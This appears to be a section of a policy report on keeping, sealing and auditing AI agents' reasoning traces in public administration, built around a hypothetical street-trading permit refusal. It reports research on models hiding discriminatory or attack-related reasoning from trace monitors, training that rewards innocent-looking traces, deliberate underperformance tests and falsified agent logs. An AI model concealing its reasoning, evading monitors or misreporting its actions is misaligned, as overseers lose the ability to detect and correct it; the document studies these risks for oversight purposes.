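An agent could also leave a fuller account than the official it replaces. The blogger markatwood, in *FOIA With a Memory*, argues that officials protect themselves by not writing things down, and compares an AI agent to "a colleague who cannot stop taking minutes". The post is opinion without data, and its view of civil servants is much harsher than the British and Canadian findings justify, but its basic observation is sound. A licensing officer could have applied a private 50-metre rule from memory for 20 years without recording it, whereas the agent needed the rule in text before it could use it in the next case.

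AI agents make an oral culture harder to maintain. A deputy head who wants fewer food carts can mention it to an officer in the corridor, and no file will show it. An agent can't act on that preference unless somebody types it into the instructions, the notes or the case file. The wording might be discreet, such as "give particular weight to pedestrian amenity", but it would be on record, and a reader could compare the refusals before and after someone added it.

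The extra text would mostly cover the agent's handling of cases. It wouldn't show why the deputy head disliked food carts, or what she said to the councillors before the city bought the agent. Models also often leave the real cause of an answer out of their traces, so more text doesn't necessarily make the account more truthful.

markatwood expects officials to respond by keeping logs on the public and disabling them for themselves. Officials wouldn't all have to agree to this. When people decide cases, each officer makes a separate choice about what to write down, and some will always be conscientious. With an agent, one administrator can change one setting, and the office will stop keeping traces for every case from then on.

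## Could retention rules change how models reason?

Saving a reasoning trace does not alter the model that wrote it. What a model writes depends on its weights, the numbers that training sets, and on the text it receives. A copy of the Mill Lane trace on a city server affects neither. The city could keep the file for 50 years, and the agent would handle the next food cart just as it would have if somebody had deleted the file that evening. (Agent memory is different, because the agent reads it.)

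A retention rule could still affect later models through the people who read the traces and the companies that sell the models. Five things would have to happen:

1. Agencies keep traces that they now lose.
2. People outside the agency read them.
3. Some of the traces embarrass the vendor enough to cost it money or reputation.
4. The vendor changes how it trains its models, or what its products show.
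5. Later models write different traces as a result.

Agencies would presumably keep more traces if a law required it and vendors supplied them. Reporters would read them, judging by how thoroughly they went through officials' chatbot logs. There is much less evidence that publishing a trace would hurt the vendor. Nobody seems to have obtained a government agent's trace yet, so no vendor has had to defend one. When the Kingsland logs came out, the stories were mostly about a city manager who had skipped a public hearing, not OpenAI. The Mill Lane trace would probably embarrass the city too, since the city let an unapproved rule decide a case. A trace in which the model remarked on the applicant's surname would be a greater risk to the vendor, because other customers use the same model.

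Vendors can also be criticized when their models' reasoning is hard to read. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable public model, and reported that its reasoning traces revealed less than those of earlier models. Gizmodo called the safety documentation "not reassuring" on this point. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, noted that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report such changes. A vendor that cleaned up its traces to avoid bad press about their contents could therefore get bad press for making them less informative.

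The evidence is strongest for the last step, because researchers have shown that training can change what models write in their traces.

### Training pressure

In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many tasks, scores the attempts, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of reasoning models usually score only the result. Training pressure on the trace is any reward or selection that changes what the model writes there. Suppose a vendor reacts to a bad news story by grading the text as well:

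*R* = *S* − λ*P*

Here *R* is the reward, *S* is the task score, *P* is a penalty for bad-looking text, and λ is the weight on that penalty. The penalty can fall because the model behaves better or only because its text looks better.

Suppose the vendor trains a licensing model to match past decisions, and the officers who made those decisions were slightly harder on people with foreign surnames. The model scores 0.9 if it uses the surname and 0.8 if it ignores it. At first its traces mention the surname openly, which brings a penalty of 1, and λ is 0.5.

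| What the model does | *S* | *P* | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the surname and writes about it | 0.9 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Ignores the surname | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Uses the surname without writing about it | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

Training favours the silent discrimination in the bottom row. Raising λ wouldn't help, because the penalty is already zero in both lower rows, which differ only in task score. The result would change if the model had to write about the surname to use it well, so that its score for silent use fell below 0.8. It would also change if the vendor penalised the discrimination itself, for example by running each application under two surnames and lowering the model's score when the decisions differed.

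In 2025 Baker and colleagues found that a model trained to avoid incriminating traces can still misbehave while its traces look innocent. For someone relying on public records, such a trace could be worse than none. Brodsky's *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

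Training a model to control its traces in one way may also make it better at controlling them in others. METR (2026) trained open-weight models on examples of reasoning that followed instructions about its form, and the models became meaningfully better at following instructions of the same general kind in a separate set of tests. A vendor might train its model to leave applicants' personal details out of traces, which would leave a city with less to redact. METR's early results suggest that this training could also make the model better at leaving out other things.

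Developers know about this risk. OpenAI has committed not to apply direct training pressure to the traces of its frontier reasoning models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, advises developers to avoid training traces to "look nice", all else being equal. Both make it less likely that a vendor would respond to an embarrassing trace by grading traces in training. But the Forum accepts that other considerations may outweigh its advice, and the companies have not yet had to follow it while newspapers were publishing their models' raw reasoning.

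### Why traces may be fragile

The fullest account of the problem is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. It gives two reasons why a trace can reveal what a model is doing. A model built on the standard design has to write out some of its reasoning to solve a hard enough problem (necessity), and models often write it out even when they don't need to (propensity).

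Comparing 40 metres with a 50-metre rule is easy, so the model wrote the Mill Lane trace mostly out of habit, not because it needed to. A vendor could probably train away that habit more easily than a need to reason in writing. If a retention rule did make traces worse, those from simple permit cases would probably deteriorate before those from complicated benefits claims. Even when a model needs to reason in writing, its trace may not be honest. Korbak and colleagues point out that a model might do the incriminating part of its reasoning unwritten and write down only the harmless part.

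Reasoning traces could become less useful in several ways. Training that rewards only results gives a model no reason to keep writing readable English, and earlier research found that models can drift away from it. Grading traces directly, for example for brevity or inoffensiveness, could make them less faithful to the model's actual reasoning, though it might also teach models to reason more safely. New designs could let models reason at length without writing anything.

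Training can also change traces indirectly. The same weights produce the trace and the answer, so rewarding polite answers may make the trace more polite too. If the people who rate answers can see the trace, their ratings may depend partly on it. If a company repeatedly uses traces to find and fix faults in its training, it may end up with models whose traces no longer reveal those faults.

This kind of selection is probably the most realistic way for a records law to affect training, because it doesn't require anyone to break a promise. Suppose a vendor tests three candidate versions of its next model on the sort of case that caused trouble last year, and releases the one with the cleanest traces. Nobody has penalised a trace during training. The chosen version's traces may be clean because it behaves better or because it writes less about how it behaves, and the vendor can't tell which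 from the traces alone.

Korbak and colleagues also considered whether developers should let users see raw traces. Users could report problems the developer had missed, but companies might then feel pushed to train their models to produce traces that looked harmless, to avoid lawsuits or bad publicity. Korbak and colleagues made no recommendation either way. Their warning deserves some weight because many of them worked at the companies whose behaviour they were predicting, but they offered no data on whether visible traces have had this effect.

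### Summaries, shorter reasoning and released traces

A vendor could also respond without retraining its main model, most simply by showing customers only polished summaries, as the large vendors already do. If disclosures embarrassed the vendor, it could instruct the model that writes the summaries to leave out more sensitive details. The original reasoning would not change, and the vendor's safety staff could still read it. The man on Mill Lane would get a summary written for readers like him, with no original to check it against. A law that accepted summaries in place of traces would encourage this.

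Retention rules could also lead to shorter reasoning. A city that has to store, search and redact every page will prefer shorter traces, and many products let customers turn down the reasoning effort. Korbak and colleagues warn that a penalty on length could make a model skip important steps. But the cost of handling records would add only a little to the incentive to shorten reasoning, because customers already pay for reasoning tokens and wait while the model produces them. A vendor could even sell a model that writes no reasoning. OpenAI tested Astra in this mode but has no current plans to offer it.

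Released traces could also end up in training data. If agencies post thousands of them online, AI companies may collect them with other web text, and later models may imitate them. Heavily redacted or carefully chosen traces could teach those models a bland official style. News stories and court rulings about traces could teach models that outsiders read traces.

The evidence for this is indirect. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that training on text written by models can make a model better at controlling its own trace. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) worked with a test model whose traces had become less revealing after training on synthetic documents. Neither study examined traces released by governments, which would presumably be a tiny share of the model-written text online. The effect could even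 be good, since plain, unedited traces might teach later models to reason plainly. A law could also forbid vendors to train on stored traces.

### Telling a model who will read its trace

The city could change its agent's traces quickly and on its own if a cautious lawyer added this sentence to the agent's standing instructions: "Your reasoning is a public record and may be released." The agent would read it before every case. Federal Reserve policymakers spoke differently once they knew about the transcripts, and a model might likewise write differently.

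Evidence from early 2026 suggested that models couldn't control their reasoning traces very well. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published that March, measured how well models can shape their traces on request, which OpenAI calls controllability. The study used more than 13,000 tasks, each combining an ordinary problem with an instruction about the trace, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The 13 models tested succeeded between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often kept failing even after writing in the trace that they were not following the instruction.

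Telling the models they were being monitored raised the scores slightly. Larger models had more control, but control fell when models reasoned for longer. It also fell with more reinforcement learning, by a factor of more than ten in one open model. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk at the time and described the test as an early warning for later models.

Six months later the scores were much higher. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of traces between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. In one example, OpenAI asked Astra a history question and told it to think about anything else in its trace. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly.

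OpenAI also tested whether telling Astra about a monitor changes its trace. It instructed the model to attack a decoy computer system. In some runs it added that a monitor would see the model's trace but not its actions, though it did not ask the model to hide anything. Astra wrote much less in those runs, and occasionally nothing. A monitor that read only the trace caught every successful attack in the runs without the warning but missed a substantial share in the runs with it. A monitor that also saw the actions caught every successful attack even with the warning. In a different test, where OpenAI asked the model to underperform on purpose, mentioning the monitor made little difference.

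Attacking a decoy system is very different from assessing a street-trading permit application, and nobody seems to have tested how models write when they expect journalists or judges to read the result. The city could test this cheaply by running old applications 50 times with the lawyer's sentence and 50 times without it, then comparing the traces' length and how often they mention the stored rule. Until then, leaving the sentence out would be wise. This may not work forever, because a model could learn from its training data that public bodies keep traces and recognise that it is working for one.

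The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before release, reported similar trends in December 2026. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, recent models were better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their traces when explicitly told to, but they struggled to keep it up when the traces ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI had no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use.

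### What else is making traces less informative

None of these changes came from a records law. Astra's traces became less revealing even though OpenAI doesn't give customers the raw traces and is "fairly confident" that it put no significant direct grading pressure on them.

Most of the decline came from length, because Astra wrote shorter traces than GPT-5.6 Sol and more often left them empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length, most but not all of the gap closed. In one test, researchers added a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, while the reasons in its trace looked independent of it. Yet Astra cited the opinion in its final answers more often than its predecessor did. A city using Astra might therefore sometimes find an influence in a letter that is missing from the trace, which is a reason to keep and compare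 both.

With Astra, control over the trace rose during reinforcement learning, the opposite of what the March study had found in the open model. The rise surprised people at OpenAI too. In December 2025, OpenAI had examined two of its large reinforcement learning runs and found that they did little harm to monitorability, though it cautioned that much larger runs might be different. In September 2026, it was still investigating why control had risen with Astra.

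Its November study followed two warning signs through the stages of building a model. One was controllability, and the other was the ability to solve problems with no written reasoning. The second improved as the underlying model got better at predicting text. Researchers measure that skill by perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*-th token of a real text, and *N* is the number of tokens. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower figure. Some changes to the design of the network also helped models to work without writing, while reinforcement learning and model-written training data could increase controllability. OpenAI concedes that these two measures are imperfect substitutes for monitorability, but expects that more intelligent models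 will be harder to monitor through their traces.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link between lower perplexity and unwritten reasoning, and asks all the leading companies to publish their own figures. This is an uncomfortable finding, because better prediction of text is one of the main things that AI companies are trying to achieve. They are unlikely to give it up to keep traces readable.

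AISI's results show how quickly unwritten reasoning has improved. Without writing any working, Astra solved competition mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技. The limit for earlier models in the test was about six minutes. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's announcement, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of the properties are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

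Compared with these forces, a retention rule would probably have little effect on how models reason. It would work only through the vendor's fear of embarrassment, and for now most agencies don't receive raw traces. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026) draws on 25 expert interviews and identifies more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. Public release of traces would add one more pressure, and nobody has measured how large it would be.

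The possibility that retention rules could change how models reason should not be dismissed, for two reasons. First, as models need less writing to get through ordinary casework, any reasoning they still write out will depend more on habit, which may take less pressure to change than a need would. Second, governments have more control over their own records laws than over how well the next model predicts text, so they could avoid passing a law that made the problem slightly worse.

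The trend matters more for what a retention rule could achieve. A city that kept every trace from a model like Astra might find many of its files nearly empty, especially for simple refusals. It would then have to work out what had happened from the event log, the saved notes and reruns with changed inputs.

### The case for hiding raw traces

The Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend that companies publish raw traces. It wants developers to be able to put faithful reasoning first, without outside pressure to "sanitize" or "curate" it. A vendor has little reason to polish traces that nobody outside the company sees. But if newspapers can quote the false starts, rude guesses and rejected ideas in them, the vendor's lawyers and press office will want fewer of these, and training the model to write cleaner traces is an easy way to get that. The company's own monitors would then lose a source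 of warnings that might have prevented serious harm.

OpenAI made a related argument in 2025, comparing the trace to a private space where a model can think what it likes without punishment. This resembles the argument for the deliberative process exemption, but it doesn't depend on software feeling inhibited, because the vendor, rather than the model, has a reputation to protect and controls the training.

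The argument is plausible, and it gives a reason for hiding traces beyond commercial secrecy. But Astra's case shows that traces can deteriorate even when hidden, and no study seems to have compared similar models with visible and hidden traces to see whether the hidden traces stay more honest. The Forum's members also have other reasons to keep traces private, such as stopping competitors from copying their models' reasoning.

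Hiding traces also leaves the vendor as the only party able to check them. In the autumn of 2026, O'Keefe and Winter objected in *Suspicious Minds* to capability gains that make AI systems harder to scrutinize, citing a series of incidents in which companies' AI agents had broken into outside systems. If an agent refuses a benefit or a permit, the public body must answer for the decision and can't reasonably refer the applicant to the vendor's internal monitors.

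The arguments for secrecy count much more against publishing traces than against keeping them. The press office would have little to worry about if the archive stayed closed for some years or if only auditors could read it. An auditor might report that an agent had applied an unapproved rule in 90 cases, without quoting its reasoning. The vendor could satisfy that auditor only by changing what the agent does, but if a newspaper printed an ugly sentence from a trace, the vendor could respond by keeping such sentences out of traces.

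### Public buyers as a counterweight

Public bodies can create pressure to clean up traces, but as customers they could also discourage it. If governments refused to buy agents without readable, unedited traces, vendors that polished their traces would lose some contracts to vendors that kept them informative.

Recent research suggests that vendors could meet such a demand. Bakker and Anwar added a training stage that rewards a trace for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this by mutual information:

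*I*(*T*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *T*)

where *T* is the trace, *Y* is the output, and *H* is uncertainty. If refusal and approval are equally likely before anybody reads the trace, the uncertainty is one bit. A trace that settles the question removes all of it and scores 1, and an irrelevant trace scores 0. The method doesn't require a monitor to judge the text, so it avoids directly rewarding the model for fooling one.

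The method improved monitorability in all three test models whose traces had become less useful through training. One had been trained for brevity, one against a monitor, and one on synthetic documents. In models with undamaged traces, the method made unsafe responses easier to predict and increased the trace's influence on the final answer.

This is encouraging, but an informative trace may not be truthful. If the Mill Lane agent always wrote that the pavement was too narrow before it refused a cart, a reader could predict every refusal from its traces without learning about the 50-metre rule. Experts AISI interviewed also disagreed about whether training a model to support oversight would carry over to real use.

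A buyer that chose the agent whose traces read best would therefore create the pressure that Korbak and colleagues feared. It should ask for results on tests where the right answer is known, such as whether a reader can detect that a stored note changed the decision. The tests that Guan and colleagues released could be a starting point, though somebody with access to the raw traces would have to run them. A vendor might tune its model to do well on a published test, so the buyer would need some private cases too. Prompting alone may not be enough to inflate a score. When OpenAI told Astra to be more monitorable in one of these tests, its score did not improve, although telling it to be less monitorable lowered the score.

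Readable traces might also require more computation or reduce a model's capability, a tradeoff OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". A licensing office could probably accept this, but a tax authority investigating complicated fraud might not want to give up any capability.

It is unclear whether public buyers have enough influence to get vendors to improve traces, though a national government could probably get a vendor's attention if several departments asked for the same thing. No government appears to have made trace quality a condition of a large contract, so the idea that procurement would improve traces is untested, as is the fear that disclosure would make them worse.

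## What would a workable retention rule require?

Governments may have little influence over how the next model writes, but they can decide which traces to keep, for how long, and who may read them. There are five main options:

- keep everything from every run
- keep only final outputs, such as the refusal letter
- keep event logs but not reasoning traces
- keep traces for consequential decisions and incidents
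- keep traces sealed, so that auditors and courts can read them first and the public later

None of these options does well on all four of evidence, privacy, cost and the effect on what people and models write. A mixture would probably work best, with event logs and copies of the agent's notes kept for every case, and sealed traces kept only for refusals, incidents and a sample of approvals.

### What governments already ask for

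The Department of the Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection, and Freedom of Information* (2025) comes closest to a keep-everything rule. The memo requires owners of AI systems to retain all user interactions as official records, and says to capture "input, output, iteration, interaction, feedback, and adaptation". But it also tells owners to identify which parts of each exchange qualify as official records, which would be unnecessary if everything did. An owner could reasonably take this to mean that they should capture everything and then sort it. The memo doesn't mention agents or reasoning traces.

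The National Archives of Australia asks for less. Its *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* bases how much an agency should keep on risk. Staff can discard most prompts and minor drafts once they have finished with them. If an AI system makes decisions with little oversight, the agency should document how the system reached each one, as far as possible, and may also need to keep the prompts, sources and other inputs. If the agency can't capture enough evidence, it should reconsider whether AI is suitable for the job. This would be a good rule for Mill Lane, although the guidance doesn't mention reasoning traces.

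State Records of South Australia, the state's archive, asks how significant a prompt or output was to the agency's decision. One of its examples of a potentially significant prompt is quite like Mill Lane: an official asks an AI to study four earlier refusals and draft a new one "for the same reasons". A request to check spelling is at the other extreme. The page mentions agentic AI only as one type of system and doesn't discuss traces.

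The State Records Office of Western Australia's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Record Keeping* (2026) points to a state privacy principle that requires public bodies to create or capture "key records" when they use personal information to make significant automated decisions about individuals. Notifications and assessments are examples of key records, but traces might not be, and the paper does not cover traces or agents.

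The New Zealand Government's *Public information and AI* works through four scenarios: summarising meetings, answering the public through a chatbot, running a pilot and drafting advice. None involves an agent that decides cases. For the chatbot, an agency may need to keep a representative sample of conversations and any advice that counts as official communication. Sampling would be useful for agents too. Archives New Zealand's older guidance, *Artificial intelligence and public and local authority records* (2023), treats AI outputs as public records and asks agencies to document how AI affected them, but doesn't mention traces.

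Three other Australian bodies do address agents. One of them, Public Record Office Victoria, lists agentic AI separately and wants records that can show an agent acted lawfully, with authority and on accurate information. It also recommends documenting "the intermediate logic" behind a decision. That could include a reasoning trace, but an agency could also meet the recommendation with a flow chart.

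Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025), from the New South Wales government, is closer to the event-log option. It suggests that agencies make sure they can export an agent's inputs, actions, outputs and timestamps in case someone challenges a result. It doesn't list the reasoning trace, and it isn't mandatory.

Only the *Agentic AI addendum*, which Australia's federal Digital Transformation Agency published in June 2026, names chain-of-thought. Agencies must explain how their agents make decisions, and the addendum suggests using reasoning models and capturing the "thinking process" as one way to do this. If the reasoning might reveal personal information, agencies can use an auditable record of the decision instead.

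The addendum is a useful start, but it doesn't set a retention period for traces. The passage also seems to assume that a trace shows how the model decided, and the hint experiments give good reason to doubt that. A substitute record has the same weakness as a vendor's summary, because someone or something has to write it and may leave out the 50-metre rule. The substitute would work better as a public version, with the original kept under restricted access.

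### Reading costs more than storage

Suppose a large department's agents complete 10,000 runs a day and write 50,000 tokens of reasoning in each. At about four bytes per token, they produce

10,000 × 50,000 × 4 = 2,000,000,000 bytes

or 2 GB of text a day. A year's worth is 730 GB. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing it would cost about $15 a month. Even if backups, security and search software made that 20 times higher, the bill would be only about $300.

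Reading the text is far more expensive. A trace of 50,000 tokens is about 37,500 English words, which would take two and a half hours to read at 250 words a minute. If staff time costs $40 an hour, reading one trace costs $100. Reading one day's traces would take 25,000 hours, or roughly 15 years of full-time work for one person.

Nobody needs to read every trace, so most of the cost arises when somebody requests them. Storing the traces behind 200 refusals would take 40 megabytes and cost less than a cent a month. If a journalist asked for those traces, reading them once would take 500 hours and cost $20,000. Redaction would add to that, because someone has to find each private detail, decide whether an exemption applies, black it out and check the result.

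Traces for simple permits would take much less time to review. The two-page trace from Mill Lane would take about four minutes to read, and 200 like it would take about 13 hours. Software could do a first round of redaction, though a person would probably still have to check for names it had missed. If the city used an AI agent for this, the agent might write a new trace listing the names it was removing, and the city would have to protect that trace as well.

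Many offices are struggling to keep up with public records requests. According to Public Spectrum's *Modernising records, empowering data governance*, Victoria, Australia, received a record 58,151 freedom-of-information requests in 2024–25. Only 76.6% of decisions met the legal deadlines, down from 95% a decade earlier. These figures cover requests of every kind, but an office that is already late will find long reasoning traces hard to handle.

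Saving disk space is a poor reason to delete traces, but keeping fewer of them can still save money because staff have less to search and redact. Event logs are cheaper to release than traces of the same length because software can remove the column of applicants' names, whereas a trace may mention a name anywhere.

### The five rules compared

No government has tried these rules on reasoning traces, so the effects in the last column are predictions.

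| Rule | Evidence preserved | Privacy | Cost | Effect on what gets written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | The most | Worst, because it includes everyone in routine cases | Cheap to store, expensive to search and redact | More guarded prompts; some pressure on vendors to polish traces |
| Keep only final outputs | The least | Best | Lowest | Little pressure on traces, but little reason to check the agent's notes |
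| Keep event logs but not traces | Good on what the agent did, weaker on why | Mixed, because database results contain personal details | Moderate | More care over approvals; little pressure on traces |
| Keep traces for consequential decisions and incidents | Good for people the agent refused, poor for comparing them with others | Better than keeping everything | Moderate | Pressure falls on the traces most likely to cause embarrassment |
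| Keep traces sealed | Depends on which traces the agency keeps | Fewer readers, but the details remain on file | Auditors' time now, redaction later | Less pressure on vendors than early publication |

The privacy column matters most for people who have no dispute with the city, such as a trader whose record the fines register returned by mistake. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) argues that retaining everything doesn't make an agent accountable and can expose workers and users to surveillance. It calls for limits on what people may use the logs for, who may see them and how long they are kept.

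What people could learn about the Mill Lane refusal varies just as much. The next table applies if the trace mentions the 50-metre rule and the city can obtain the trace from its vendor.

| Rule | The applicant | An auditor | A journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | The rule, and how the agent applied it to his cart | How often the rule appears in refusals and approvals | The same material, after exemptions and redaction |
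| Keep only final outputs | "Unsuitable location" | Where the agent refuses carts | The same pattern, from the letters |
| Keep event logs but not traces | That the agent read its notes and found a school 40 metres away | Whether the note changes decisions, by rerunning cases | Refusal rates, approval times and some database results |
| Keep traces for consequential decisions and incidents | The rule, and how the agent applied it to his cart | How the rule appears in refusals, but not in approvals | Redacted traces from refusals |
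| Keep traces sealed | Nothing from the trace unless he appeals or an auditor reports it | Everything that the city kept | The auditor's findings now, and the traces some years later |

Final letters alone can reveal a pattern if they include addresses. A journalist could map a year of refusals and notice that they cluster around schools. She might suspect a distance rule, but she couldn't tell whether it came from the agent's notes, an official or the model itself. The man on Mill Lane has only his own letter, so he couldn't see the pattern at all.

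Keeping event logs would be nearly enough. If the log stores what each tool returned, it will include the notes as the agent read them, so the man could see the rule. An auditor could then rerun his application with and without the rule. Without the reasoning trace, they would lose the passage that connects the rule to this particular refusal, but if the model writes very short traces, they might lose almost nothing.

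### A rule that combines them

A city could keep the event log and the relevant version of the agent's notes for every run, and decide about the trace later. The Florida League of Cities gives similar advice for AI records generally: "When in doubt, save first and sort later." The city could hold all traces under restricted access for a year, then delete the routine ones. No archive has proposed that period for traces, but Anthropic did not find one of its serious incidents from January until August. With a much shorter period, a city could easily delete the evidence before anyone knew to look for it.

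Microsoft's *Record Retention Policy for AI Governance Artifacts*, a template for organisations that run agents, sets a retention period of five years for incident reports, but only 90 days or the duration of an investigation for snapshots of an agent's session. An investigation that starts on day 100 might therefore produce a report that is kept for five years about a session whose snapshot has already been deleted.

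After the first year, the city would keep traces from three groups of cases. One is decisions that refuse, remove or reduce something a person asked for or already had. "Consequential" needs a definition like this because a city could otherwise decide that food cart permits aren't important enough to count. Washington State Archives' *Electronic Records Management* (2024) sensibly bases the retention period for AI records on their content and function. The city would therefore keep the refusal trace for as long as the permit file, or until any appeal ended if that was later.

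The second group is incidents, including complaints and cases in which the agent acted without permission. The third is a random sample of approvals. An auditor who sees only refusals might find the 50-metre rule in every trace and conclude that it causes refusals, even though the agent cites it just as often before approving a cart. New Zealand's advice to sample chatbot conversations is a precedent, though the sample would have to be random because staff could otherwise choose flattering cases.

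Access would depend on who was asking. An auditor could open the whole archive, and a court could order the trace in a case before it. The man should be able to get his own trace when he appeals, with other people's details removed. This would weaken the seal a little, because he might give the trace to a newspaper. But it would be hard to defend a system that hid a rule from the person harmed by it to protect the vendor from embarrassment.

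The public would get the redacted traces later, perhaps after five years, as with the Federal Reserve's transcripts. By then the vendor would probably have replaced the model, so the vendor would have less reason to polish the model's traces. The delay wouldn't remove the effect on officials, since Fed policymakers changed how they spoke despite the delay.

A city probably couldn't impose the seal by itself. If a state's access law already gives the public a right to a trace, a local policy can't override that right, and the legislature would have to create an exemption with an end date. The city would also need access to the raw trace, either through contract terms or by running an open-weight model on its own machines.

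### Preserving agent memory

Agent memory needs a different rule because the agent keeps changing it. The Digital Transformation Agency wants agencies to make memory auditable and to define what an agent may store, how long to keep it and how to purge it. Its introduction to the addendum adds provenance, or where information came from. Provenance would show whether an official typed the 50-metre rule or the agent inferred it from earlier cases.

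Saving each change to the notes with a time and a version number preserves every version in much less space than copying all the notes after every run. If the notes come to one megabyte, 10,000 copies a day would take 10 GB, five times as much as the traces. If every run added 100 bytes to the notes, the changes would take about one megabyte a day. If the event log also recorded which version each run read, an investigator could rebuild the notes exactly as they stood when the agent refused the cart.

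Agencies should export anything they have a duty to keep before following some of the addendum's other advice, which otherwise conflicts with preservation. The addendum recommends replacing outdated information in an agent's memory, which helps the agent but could erase the basis for an old decision. Its shutdown instructions include decommissioning the agent's memory and removing or repurposing its logs. Exporting records first seems consistent with the addendum's intent, since it elsewhere asks agencies to capture information required for record-keeping.

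The working notes, which the agent reads, and the archived notes can also have different retention rules. If the council rejects the 50-metre rule, an official should delete it from the working notes, while the archive keeps the old version with the cases it affected. If the notes contain a trader's medical details, the agent may need to lose access to those details immediately, and the archive may also have to restrict or eventually delete them.

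The agent shouldn't control the archive. Western Australia requires human oversight when organisations use AI to help dispose of records. Under the same principle, an agent could propose deleting something from its memory, but a human official would decide what happens to the archived copy. The official could approve a general rule for routine changes, since nobody could review 10,000 a day.

### Limits on training and a warning label

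The published guidance does not ban training models on stored traces, but the evidence on training pressure is a good reason for a ban. The closest published idea is Shi and DiFranzo's proposal to limit what agent logs can be used for. A city could allow the use of its traces for appeals, audits and incident investigations, but forbid the vendor to train on them.

The ban would also have to stop the vendor from using stored traces to choose which model to release. The vendor should still be free to correct decisions that broke the city's rules, as long as it doesn't reward any particular wording in the trace.

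Enforcement would be difficult because outsiders can't easily tell what a company used in training. Once the city published the traces, other companies could copy them from the web without signing the city's contract. Delayed release would reduce this problem but not solve it.

A warning label is easier. The National Archives of Australia wants agencies to mark AI content as unconfirmed if they accept it as a final record without human review, and Western Australia wants a warning on records made with AI. These labels address whether the content is accurate. A trace needs a further warning about whether it reflects the model's reasons. It might read:

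"A language model wrote this text while handling the case. It may omit factors that affected the decision or include reasons that played no part in it."

Without the last sentence, a city might use the label selectively. It could dismiss as unreliable a trace that mentioned the 50-metre rule, then cite another trace that didn't mention a man's surname as proof that the agent had treated him fairly.

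### Preserving the model version

To rerun the Mill Lane application, an investigator needs the same model as well as the same inputs. South Australia requires version controls for AI models so that changes are transparent. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) recommends identifying the model, the versions of its tools and the system controls in force, such as any requirement for an official's approval. A change to the map tool could affect refusals even if the model stayed the same.

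Recording a model's version number doesn't preserve the model. With an open-weight model, the city could save one copy of the weights and use it for every case from the period when that model was in use. With a hosted model, the city would depend on the vendor to keep the old version running. A contract could require this until the time for appeals had passed, though a vendor might charge a lot to keep an obsolete model available to one city. If the model becomes unavailable, the original trace becomes more valuable because nobody can repeat the run.

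### Checking for missing or altered records

The software that runs an agent usually writes the record of what the agent did. Agencies can protect this record with a hash chain, in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before. If anyone later changes an entry, the fingerprints no longer match. But the chain can't show that the software recorded the agent's actions accurately.

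In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made an agent's software falsify its own record to test whether a hash chain would reveal the changes. The software left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and inserted a sentence the model had never written in another 14. The hash chain passed its check in all 28. They also audited 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

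Records can also be incomplete without anyone tampering with them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, left tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs with one model. When the model sent several calls at once, the software rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection, leaving a file that looked complete.

Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal whether a record has been altered. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records and asked three AI models to detect the changes. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Another caught 85% but also flagged 42% of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, caught 37% of the altered records.

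Keeping a second record worked much better. The researchers kept an independent ledger of the messages between the agent's software and the model, then compared it with the first record. In a test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

The city's database server can already log each search of the fines register, and its email server can log each letter. If the agent's log shows three refusal letters and the email server's log shows four, the agent's log is incomplete. Checking the trace would require another logging point between the agent's software and the model, ideally run by a different department. With a hosted model, that point might record only encrypted reasoning.

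Zhao explains why incomplete records affect some claims more than others. If the city claims that its agent never reads its own notes when deciding permits, one authentic entry from Mill Lane disproves it. To support the claim, the city would need independent evidence covering every decision. Without that evidence, Zhao would have the auditor call the claim undecidable and name the missing record, which is fairer than treating a lost log as proof of innocence or guilt.

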